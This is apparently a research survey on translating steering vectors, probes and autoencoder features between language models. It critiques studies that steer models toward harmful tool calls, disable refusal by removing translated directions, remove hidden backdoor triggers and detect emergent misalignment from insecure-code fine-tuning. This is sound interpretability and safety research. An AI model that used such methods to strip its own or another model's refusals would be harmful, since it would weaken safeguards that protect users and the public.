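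The losses from joining half-models suggest that width is the smaller part of the problem. Sending the 9B model's activations down to the 2B model's width and back added 0.30 to the loss, while starting from the 2B model's own activations added 0.92. Both routes end in the same 2,304-dimensional subspace, so most of the extra loss must come from information that the smaller model hasn't computed, or has stored in a form that a linear map can't recover. If the smaller model has no vector for a concept, nobody can translate that concept upward, however wide the model is.

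Chen and colleagues translated a whole sparse autoencoder from a smaller model to a larger one, moving its encoder with the downward map and its decoder with the upward one. This keeps all its directions within the reachable subspace. The share of variance it failed to explain rose from 21% in Gemma 2B to 42% in 9B, and from 11% in GPT-2 small to 39% in GPT-2 medium. Even so, training an autoencoder for Pythia-160m from a translated one took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch to the same high level of explained variance, including the computation needed to fit the maps.

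Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to have unrelated meanings but the same grammar. They called features active on every version structural, and the rest semantic. Structural features, such as one for nouns after "the", transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. Chen and colleagues also point out that structural features are active more often, so training a map to reduce squared error favors them. That bias would make features for rare behaviors harder to translate.

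### Using small models to steer large ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a linear map exists between any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They suppose that all such models share one universal set of features, which each model compresses linearly into its own smaller space. The map would undo the first model's compression and apply the second's. Because compression into fewer dimensions can't be fully undone, the map is exact only if the second model keeps nothing that the first has discarded, which is least likely when the first model is smaller.

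One of their supporting results appears to be no better than chance. They used the 16,384 dictionary directions of a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder to predict the 16,384 directions of one for Gemma 2 2B. The total error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices. The directions in these dictionaries have length 1, so their combined length is √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 inputs would leave an error of about

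128·√(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

even if the two sets of directions were unrelated. The random matrices probably gave larger errors because their entries were larger.

Bello and colleagues tested translation more directly by moving steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B with a map fitted on ten million tokens. In the chat versions, a translated vector that suppresses refusal had about the same effect as a native one. However, they scored only 15 responses at each steering strength. If half of a model's responses are harmful, a sample of 15 has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the comparison could miss a substantial difference.

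They also tested 13 behaviors with multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, once under native steering and once under translated steering. The average correlation between the native and translated gaps ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across behaviors. These figures overstate the agreement, because the model already strongly prefers some answers without steering. At zero steering strength the correlation would be exactly 1, and it would stay high if the translated vector did nothing and the native one shifted every question equally. Correlating the changes from the unsteered scores would be more informative, as would a comparison with random vectors.

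Another of their experiments suggests a way around the limit on width. They mapped the coefficients from the 2B model's sparse autoencoder, rather than the model's activations, to the 9B model's activations. This map has thousands more inputs than the larger model has dimensions, so it isn't confined to a 2,304-dimensional subspace. Features for capital letters, dogs and French steered the larger model more effectively this way. The map still wouldn't cover the larger model's extra concepts if the smaller model's autoencoder has no features for them.

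### Mapping through the vocabulary

Researchers can also fit a map between two models without running any text through them. A model's output embedding gives each token a vector, and adding that vector to the final activation makes the token more likely. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) paired the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models and fitted a linear map between them by least squares. They then applied the map to steering vectors from the middle layers, reasoning that whatever a vector adds to the residual stream can carry through to the output.

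In Llama 3 8B, vectors translated from the 1B and 3B models usually followed the same trend as the 8B model's own vectors across a range of strengths, for behaviors including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. In GPT-2, subtracting a translated toxicity vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own. The words nearest to a translated vector often made sense for its behavior. For example, a vector for short-sighted choices, moved from the 8B Llama model to the 3B one, was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

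The method depends on the two models' token embeddings having similar geometry. To test this, Lee, Weber and colleagues compared the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens in each model. The output embeddings matched well within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but poorly within Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues both steered Gemma 2 with vectors translated by maps derived from activations, so those maps don't require similar embedding geometry.

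### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a much larger gap in size, using a steering vector that makes Qwen3 models recheck their reasoning less. Vitenko built the vector with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in one math solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to doubt its work, and edited the descriptions to predict that the solution would continue instead. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions.

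Vitenko used ridge maps to transfer this vector to three larger models, fitting each map on about 47,000 positions in web pages and reasoning traces. All the layers were about 70% of the way through their models. In the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, but layer 18 was too weak. The strengths in the table are relative to activation length, and the token savings were measured on 400 math questions.

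| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change on competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer, so the savings depended on the direction. Vitenko also built ordinary mean-difference vectors for the same purpose. In the 8B model, the native vector saved 26.7% of tokens and the vector translated from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, a transfer ratio of 0.82.

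The savings were nearly constant across sizes partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model. Among the settings that passed limits on lost accuracy and overlong answers, Vitenko chose the one whose savings came closest to the source model's. This makes the similar savings less convincing as evidence that size doesn't matter. The side effect also transferred. Accuracy on competition problems fell at every size, probably because steering removed some useful checks along with the unnecessary ones.

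The descriptions of activations transferred only partly. When Vitenko used the 1.7B model's autoencoder on the larger models through maps, the rebuilt activations explained 33% of the variance in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B model, compared with 63% in the 1.7B model. The maps alone reached 58% and 69%, so most of the loss came from the text step. The descriptions also captured little of what was particular to the larger model. They only weakly reflected where it was more or less likely than the 1.7B model to start doubting, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. Using tools trained on a small model to read a large one would mostly produce descriptions of the text the large model had just processed.

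### Harmful tool calls

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) translated a direction related to harmful tool calls, such as one asking a hiring system to filter out applicants from poor neighborhoods. They fitted each map on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts. The maps first reduced the activations to 256 principal components, far fewer than the smaller model's width, and kept only 24 to 59% of the direction's squared length. Rescaling hides this loss because it restores even a nearly erased vector to full length.

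The table compares translated and native directions at the same layer and steering strength. It shows the percentage-point change in how often the larger model proposed a harmful call.

| Models | Toward harmful calls, translated | Toward, native | Away from harmful calls, translated | Away, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 | −10.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +45.8 | −35.2 | −29.9 |

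The transfer ratios range from 0.49 to 1.17. In a third pair, Qwen3.5 9B to 27B, the translated direction raised harmful calls by 76.0 points and the native one by 0.9. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the selection procedure had given the translated direction twice the strength. The translated directions had little effect on accuracy in legitimate tool use, with changes between −2.2 and +0.1 points.

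Random directions changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.6 points. In a harder control on Llama 70B, however, a direction estimated from shuffled labels raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the translated direction did, so much of the increase may come from a general push toward making tool calls. The measured reduction also depended heavily on which AI model judged the calls, ranging from 12 to 39 points in Llama 70B. The method requires access to the larger model's activations, both to fit the map and to choose the strength.

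### Whether the size gap matters

These experiments show no clear decline in transfer as the size gap between models grows. Bonás and colleagues got higher transfer ratios from Llama 8B to 70B than from Ministral 8B to 14B. Vitenko's direction worked in a model with 138 times as many parameters as its source. But differences between the two model families could also have affected the first result, and tuning of the steering strength could have affected the second. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

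A better test would translate vectors for one behavior from progressively smaller models into the same larger model. Measuring each vector at a range of strengths would show whether vectors from smaller models have less effect, need greater strength or do more damage. The Pythia family would suit this test because its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and share their training data. The test would also need to measure each native vector in its own source model, because a very small model may have a poor vector for the behavior.

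### Shared data and tokenizers

A shared tokenizer makes it easier to fit a map between two models, because every activation in one has an exact counterpart in the other. It also provides the pairs of vocabulary vectors that Lee, Weber and colleagues use. Models with different tokenizers need another way to match positions, which is a problem when mapping between models from different developers.

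The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate. None of these experiments varied how much data the models shared, and developers often don't publish their data, so Lee, Weber and colleagues had to assume that models in a family share much of it. Zhou and colleagues' English and French models had no training text in common but still matched well after a rotation, which suggests that shared data isn't essential.

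Models in a family can also share more than training data. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning an 8B model and training the pruned models on larger models' predictions. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B to imitate a larger model, and the smaller Qwen3 models learned partly from the outputs of larger ones. These methods could make the models' activations easier to align than those of models trained separately, so the results for GPT-2, Pythia and transfer from Llama 8B to 70B are better evidence about independent training.

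The Greek vectors suggest that the text used to fit the map may matter more than the text used to train the models. For a vector that controls refusal in a chat model, the fitting text should include chat-formatted conversations, with turn markers, on subjects the model is meant to refuse. Bello and colleagues accordingly added real chat logs when they fitted their map between the chat versions of Gemma.

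## Translating interventions between model families

A map between model families must account for differences in tokenizer, training text, number of layers and post-training (the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The first difficulty is deciding which activations to compare.

### Pairing tokens and layers

If two models use different tokenizers, one might split "misaligned" into "mis" and "aligned" and the other into "misal" and "igned", so their activations aren't comparable until the end of the word. The usual solution is to pair only the activations at the last token of each text, because by then both models have processed the whole text.

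Maps between model families have far fewer activation pairs for fitting than the millions of tokens available within a family. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, had 5,400 pairs, one per question, for their general-purpose maps among eleven models from five families. Sadeghi and Becker, who compared probes and steering vectors across Llama, Qwen and Gemma, got two pairs from each Wikipedia sentence by running both the full sentence and its first half.

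Relative depth can be a poor guide to which layers correspond between models. Armstrong and colleagues added each model's native refusal vector at three depths and a range of strengths, and recorded how many harmless prompts the model refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector could make the model refuse every prompt when added a quarter or half of the way through, but at most 6% of prompts when added three quarters of the way through. In Qwen2.5-72B, it had no effect at the two shallower depths but could make the model refuse every prompt at the deepest.

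Sudakov and colleagues trained maps between models in which the correspondence between layers is learned. They used about 1,000 general conversations to train one map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each map predicts every layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of the source model's layers. The weights typically covered a band of neighboring layers, and the band was deeper for deeper target layers. Restricting the mixture to a single layer worsened every retrieval score, and the method helped most when the two models differed in family or depth.

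Post-training can also leave the target model with little of the behavior that the vector controls. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, while the other ten models refused 64 to 95%. Mistral's own refusal vector made it refuse at most 20% of harmless prompts, so a translated vector would have had only a small effect to reproduce.

### One map for several concepts

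Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the most favorable early results in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They translated vectors for eleven concepts among the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Four of the six ordered pairs cross between Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful after steering toward harm.

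| Source and target | No steering | Native | Translated, map fitted on the same concept | Translated, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |
| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |

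With a map fitted on the same concept, the translated vectors look as good as the native ones. But this is weak evidence about translation, because Huang and colleagues fitted those maps on the very texts that define the steering vectors, using least squares with no penalty. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, such a map can generally match every text exactly:

M·h_A = h_B

Averaging over the texts with the concept and those without it, then subtracting, gives

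M·v_A = v_B

In that case, translation only re-derives the target model's native mean difference. This probably happened for seven of the concepts, which Huang and colleagues took from Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Those tests have at most about 1,000 pairs of texts each, while the source models have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. On all seven, the answer probabilities under translated and native steering differed by at most 2.1 percentage points. For harmfulness, Huang and colleagues used the main direction of variation among the differences instead of their mean, so the translated and native vectors need not match exactly.

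Fitting the map on a different concept is a fairer test. Transfer ratios for harmfulness then ranged from 0.36 to 0.98 between families and were 0.35 and 0.38 between the two Llama models, so transfer between families was not obviously worse than transfer within one. Huang and colleagues conclude that different concepts share one linear map, and report that steering failed to beat the unsteered model in only 17 of 216 cases. However, 22 of the 108 entries in their results table are no better than the unsteered model, though the difference is often small. A map fitted on one concept usually moved another concept in the right direction, but often lost much of the effect.

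Huang and colleagues also tried copying vectors unchanged between the two Llama models, which have the same width. The copied vector for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) lowered the probability of the corrigible answer in Llama 3.1 from 82% to 48%, while the translated vector raised it to 91%. A second control replaced the fitted map with a random matrix and also left most answers near 50%, but it was much too strong. The distances Huang and colleagues report between matrices imply that the random entries had a standard deviation of 1, and such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer. The answers near 50% may therefore only show that vectors of this length disrupted the model.

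Their test of small models steering larger ones stayed within one model family. A vector from Qwen2 0.5B made Qwen2 7B give harmful responses 86% of the time, although it never raised the rate in the 0.5B model above 54%. Its weaker effect in the smaller model therefore didn't mean the vector was useless. They again fitted the map on texts about the concept itself.

In 2025, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues applied translation to safety tasks in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. They transferred between models vectors that induce refusal and vectors that remove backdoors, behaviors that training has tied to a hidden trigger in the prompt. They also introduced a harder task, in which the trigger unlocks useful knowledge, to test whether an intervention can remove the backdoor and keep the knowledge.

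Oozeer and colleagues ran experiments across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but only the pairs that combine two families are evidence of transfer between families. Their finding that smaller models can help align larger ones doesn't depend on such transfer. Their "lightweight safety switches", maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version, each stay within one family. According to Armstrong and colleagues, all the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and each map was trained on data from the task it was meant to transfer. It is therefore unclear how well a more general map would have worked.

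### When the native vector barely works

In *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026), Agarwal covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models and found a win rate of 71.0% for translated vectors. Pinto cites win rates of 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the translated vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Native steering added only 2.3 points to the baseline, too small an effect for this comparison to show whether translation succeeded or failed. The transfer ratio would be (71.0 − 65.7)/(68.0 − 65.7) = 2.3, as if vectors from other models worked more than twice as well as a model's own, but a difference of a point or two would change that ratio greatly.

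### Detecting misalignment and controlling it

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The standard example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful advice or deceptive answers to questions that aren't about programming. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an activation direction behind this effect in small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models.

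Syed fine-tuned all four models on the same 6,000 or so examples of insecure code. Each model's misalignment direction was its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before, measured on the same 115 prompts. None of the prompts asked for code, and Syed measured misalignment by counting the answers that contained code anyway. Such answers are easy to count, but they are only a rough substitute for harmful advice or deception. The count was 4 before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 after. When Syed fine-tuned a Qwen model on secure code instead, no direction separated the activations before fine-tuning from those after, so the misalignment direction reflected the insecure examples and not fine-tuning in general.

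Syed then translated each direction to the other three models and tested separately whether it could detect misalignment and whether it could control it. The detection test measured how accurately the translated direction distinguished a fine-tuned model's activations from the original's. Gemma's direction was 87% accurate in Llama and 90% in Ministral, compared with 99.6% for native directions. Qwen's direction was only 23% accurate in Gemma, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The effect size reported for Gemma to Llama, 222.9, is also puzzling. If it is in standard deviations, as the paper's methods suggest, it would allow almost perfect separation, not 87%.

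For control, Syed subtracted the direction while the fine-tuned model answered the prompts. Native directions cut the number of answers with code by 21 to 51. Translated directions cut it by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve ordered pairs, which seems nearly as good. But random directions of the same length, or directions at right angles to the translated one, had comparable effects in these pairs. The same kinds of control changed at most 2 answers when Syed matched them to the native directions in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. (Gemma's native direction was a borderline case.)

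Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to any disturbance near the misalignment direction. That alone wouldn't explain why random directions had almost no effect at the native length. A simpler explanation is that the maps produced much longer vectors, which Syed's steering formula doesn't rescale, and that any vector that long would have suppressed the code. Measuring side effects on ordinary text would help decide between these explanations.

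The maps may also have had little chance of translating the direction correctly, because Syed apparently fitted them on activations from the models before fine-tuning. Those activations contain no examples of the change that fine-tuning causes, which is what the maps had to translate.

### The text used to fit the map

Armstrong and colleagues tested the effect of the fitting text directly. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters; 92 of the 110 ordered pairs cross families. They fitted ridge maps on unlabeled prompts and used them to translate a refusal vector, a sentiment probe and a correctness direction, which scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions. A model counted as a target for the refusal vector only if its native vector raised refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points,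 which avoids the problem in Agarwal's comparison. All vectors, including the random controls, had the same length.

The table gives transfer ratios. ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal vector | Correctness on ARC | Correctness on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
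| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Grade-school math only | 0.02 | −0.66 | 0.15 |

For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions that Armstrong and colleagues had not used to compute or test the vector. Using only 16 of each gave the same average ratio, but the weakest of 500 such runs had a ratio of 0.44, so a small sample can still fail. Random vectors sent through the general map had a ratio of about zero for refusal.

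In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming while steered with a refusal vector translated from Qwen2.5-7B. It answered normally when the translation map was fitted on ordinary questions. When the task prompts were added to the fitting text, it refused in the same words as it did under its native refusal vector.

These ratios come from one strength per target model, the lowest tested strength at which the native vector made the model refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. Over the whole range of strengths, the ratio was 0.67 for ordinary questions and 0.95 with task prompts, so the choice of strength doesn't explain the result.

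The vectors could also disable refusal. Before the intervention, a safety classifier flagged at most 8% of responses to harmful prompts as unsafe. Subtracting each activation's component along a translated direction raised that share to between 33% and 54%, depending on the map, while using native directions raised it to 53%.

To explain the pattern, Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much of a vector survives the map's penalty, which shrinks it most along directions in which the fitting texts vary little. The coverage score is

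c = length of the vector after this shrinking ÷ original length

Suppose a vector has a component of 3 along a direction in which the fitting texts vary a lot, and a component of 4 along one in which they barely vary. Its length is 5. If the penalty multiplies these components by 0.99 and 0.1, they become 2.97 and 0.4. The length falls to 3.0, so c = 3.0/5 = 0.60.

If the two models' activations correspond linearly on these texts, then, apart from noise, the angle θ between the translated and native vectors satisfies

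sin θ ≤ κ·√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the vector. With κ = 1, a score of 0.60 allows an angle of up to 53 degrees, and a score of 0.95 allows at most 18 degrees. In the refusal experiments, runs with scores of at least 0.95 had an average transfer ratio of 0.99, while runs below 0.8 had a ratio of 0.04.

The coverage score requires no labels from the target model, so researchers can calculate it before steering anything. But it doesn't help them decide which models to pair. Among refusal maps fitted on the same ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with the transfer ratio. To choose a source model, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the source with the smallest change raised the average transfer ratio for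 refusal from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the best source in hindsight.

The fitting text needs to cover the format of the model's input as well as its subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the ratio on ARC was only 0.16, because the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer and the fitting text contained only questions.

Coverage could also explain the results in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), where maps fitted on one subject failed on others. In the larger study, single-subject maps explained 48% of the variance on new prompts about the same subject but usually did worse than a constant guess on other subjects. One map fitted on all nine subjects did about as well on average as the nine separate maps.

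### Whether the models share a mechanism

Translating a refusal vector has little practical advantage over computing a new one in the target model. A native vector computed from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts had a ratio of 0.97, and whoever collects the prompts already knows which are harmful. Translation is more useful for correctness, because computing a native direction requires labeled answers. On ARC, the translated direction performed about as well as a native one computed from 25 labeled questions.

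Armstrong and colleagues argue that successful transfer of the refusal vector shows that different models share the mechanism behind refusal. The ratio of 1.02 is weaker support for this than it appears, because a map fitted to many harmful and harmless prompts must reproduce the difference between them to fit well. Any two models that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and refuse when pushed toward the harmful side, could pass this test even if they had little else in common. The ratio of 0.54 from ordinary questions is lower but more informative, because those questions weren't chosen to show the contrast. Together with the near-zero results for random vectors, it is good evidence that the models share some structure relevant to refusal.

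### How much family and size matter

The average transfer ratios in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments were similar within and between families, except for correctness on ARC with a general map.

| Intervention | Fitting text | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | Ordinary questions | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Refusal vector | With task prompts | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Correctness on ARC | Ordinary questions | 0.45 | 0.11 |
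| Correctness on ARC | With task prompts | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA | Ordinary questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA | With task prompts | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Sudakov and colleagues found a much larger family effect for one source model, Llama-3.2-1B. In their refusal-related experiments, transfer from this model was far stronger to other Llama models than to Qwen models. Their fitting text, which was smaller and didn't focus on harmful requests, may partly explain this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Armstrong and colleagues used ordinary questions, which also lacked that focus, and found only a small family difference in refusal. An average over many pairs can also hide a poor result for one source model, so a safety team should test the particular pair it plans to use.

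Size also mattered less than earlier work suggested. Armstrong and colleagues cite Agarwal's finding that transfer between architectures gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters. But when the fitting text included task prompts, the two smallest targets in Armstrong's study, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, had ratios of 0.97 and 1.02 for refusal. These two models were unreliable only as sources of the ARC direction, for which every larger source had an average ratio of at least 0.86. Neither small model's native ARC direction had improved that model's accuracy by the 5 points required for inclusion as a target, so there was little of value to translate.

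Some models may be easier to steer with translated vectors than others, but results for the same model differ between studies. Syed found that no direction from another model could control Gemma-2-2B. Yet Gemma-2-2B was the easiest target for Armstrong and colleagues' refusal vectors when the maps were fitted on ordinary questions, with an average ratio of 0.81. Qwen2.5-7B was the hardest, at 0.12. The two studies used different behaviors, layers and fitting text, so a model that doesn't respond to one translated vector may still respond to another.

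### A vector from a diffusion model

All of these models write from left to right, but LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion language model, which starts with an answer made of blank tokens and fills them in over several rounds. Each token's activation can depend on the tokens before and after it. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) reports that removing a single direction could suppress refusal in models of this type. In one trained on English and Chinese, directions found in either language worked well in the other. But a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B didn't reliably work in Llama 3 8B.

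Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that how a model represents safety constraints depends on its architecture. Their experiment can't establish this, because their method doesn't include a fitted map, and McCann's results with Pythia suggest that a copied direction would fail even between models of identical design. A better test would translate the direction with a map and compare the result with a translation from another left-to-right model.

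In their experiments, LLaDA had a working refusal direction at the formatting tokens before the user's request, because those tokens can draw on the request that follows. In Llama, the activations at those tokens are the same for every request, so the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests there is exactly zero. A map between the two models would therefore need to pair activations from the end of the request or later.

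## Whether probes transfer better than steering vectors

Some of Syed's translated misalignment directions could detect misalignment in the new model, but none reliably controlled it better than a random vector. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this difference holds more generally by moving probes and steering vectors for the same concepts between the same three models. Probes usually kept more of their performance, though the size of the gap depends partly on how one measures it.

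### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe only has to score texts with the concept higher than texts without it, and it can use activation entries unrelated to the concept to do so. Suppose the first entry of a toy model's activation is sentiment plus length, and the second is length. Sentiment is 1 for favorable reviews and −1 for unfavorable ones, and both groups have the same average length. Subtracting the unfavorable reviews' mean activation from the favorable reviews' mean then gives (2, 0). The second entry doesn't differ on average between the groups, but a probe can subtract it from the first to remove length and recover sentiment.

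The vector (2, 0) makes a poor probe. An unfavorable review of length 3 has activation (2, 3) and scores 4, while a favorable one of length 0 has activation (1, 0) and scores 2. The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the length and leaves the sentiment, so the two reviews score −1 and 1.

With steering, by contrast, adding (1, −1) to an activation raises sentiment by 2 but also lowers length by 1, so the model would continue as if the text were shorter. Adding (2, 0) raises sentiment by the same amount without changing length.

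The general form of the correction is the Fisher discriminant, the best linear probe when both classes have normally distributed activations with the same spread:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. The matrix Σ, the within-class covariance, records how much the entries vary, separately and together, among texts of the same class. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between this probe and the mean difference:

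w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), rescaled to length 1

A small λ corrects almost fully for variation within each class. As λ grows, the correction becomes negligible and the result approaches the mean difference. λ is given in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance of an entry.

The experiments covered this range of λ in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA and Yelp reviews. Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. At a fixed side effect K, steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, much nearer the mean difference. In a sweep over ten layers, the best λ was lower for detection than for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

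A good probe can therefore be a weak steering vector. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the models' preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. But that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same kind of text that they steered. The difference between probing and steering was clearest in Gemma, where the mean differences steered well but had AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.63.

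Logistic regression and mean-difference directions are sometimes almost the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 between them for compassion. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more, the similarity fell to 0.80. When classes overlap more, correcting for variation within each class helps the classifier more.

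Other studies also find that how well a direction detects a behavior is a poor guide to how well it controls that behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Comparisons of probing and steering may therefore involve directions of unequal quality. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which covers medical questions, the probe's confidence on a question had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering on that question.

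Steering can also work where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), vectors steered models to the right answer even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, couldn't decode that answer at any layer. A small trained network did decode the answer in five of ten such cases, so some of the decoding failures came from the choice of decoder.

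### The two transfer rules

The forward map M converts a steering vector v from model A into M·v for model B. A probe w instead requires the reverse map N, which predicts h_A from h_B. The probe becomes Nᵀw, so that each text keeps its old score. Chen and colleagues had used both rules within model families.

For example, suppose M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first entry and halves the second. Its inverse is N = diag(0.5, 2). The steering vector v = (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), and the probe w = (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The probe's score on the steering vector is 1 + 1 = 2 in the old model and 2·0.5 + 0.5·2 = 2 in the new one. Moving the probe by the steering rule would instead turn it into (2, 0.5) and change the score to 4.25.

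The wrongly moved probe changes scores by different factors, which can change their ranking. If all scores changed by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same and the error would be harmless. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both scored 1 in the old model. In the new model they become (2, 0) and (0, 0.5). The correct probe still scores both 1, but the wrongly moved probe scores them 4 and 0.25.

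The error is just as serious in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma by the steering rule, the probes kept −10% to 17% of the native above-chance AUROC, compared with 86% to 91% under the correct rule. Mean differences moved out of Gemma by the probe rule kept −13% to 7% of the native steering effect, compared with 62% to 81% under the correct rule. A researcher who applied one rule to both would have wrongly concluded that Gemma and the other models had little in common.

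Maps fitted by ridge regression also treat probes and steering vectors differently. The regression predicts each entry of h_A separately from h_B, and a weighted sum of those predictions is the same as a direct prediction of the weighted sum. Nᵀw is therefore exactly the probe one would get by training a new regression in model B to predict the old probe's scores on the fitting texts, so the translated probe is fitted to the quantity it is meant to produce. A translated steering vector is not fitted to its intended effect, because the forward map is fitted only to predict activations, not how model B's later layers respond to them.

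### Three models and three concepts

Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia to fit maps in both directions between their three models. They then compared translated probes and mean differences with the native ones, again at a fixed side effect. A third concept, "unknown", marked questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct. Steering toward it was meant to make the model decline to answer. The table gives transfer ratios, with chance subtracted for the probes.

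| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | Unknown, probe | Unknown, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
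| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

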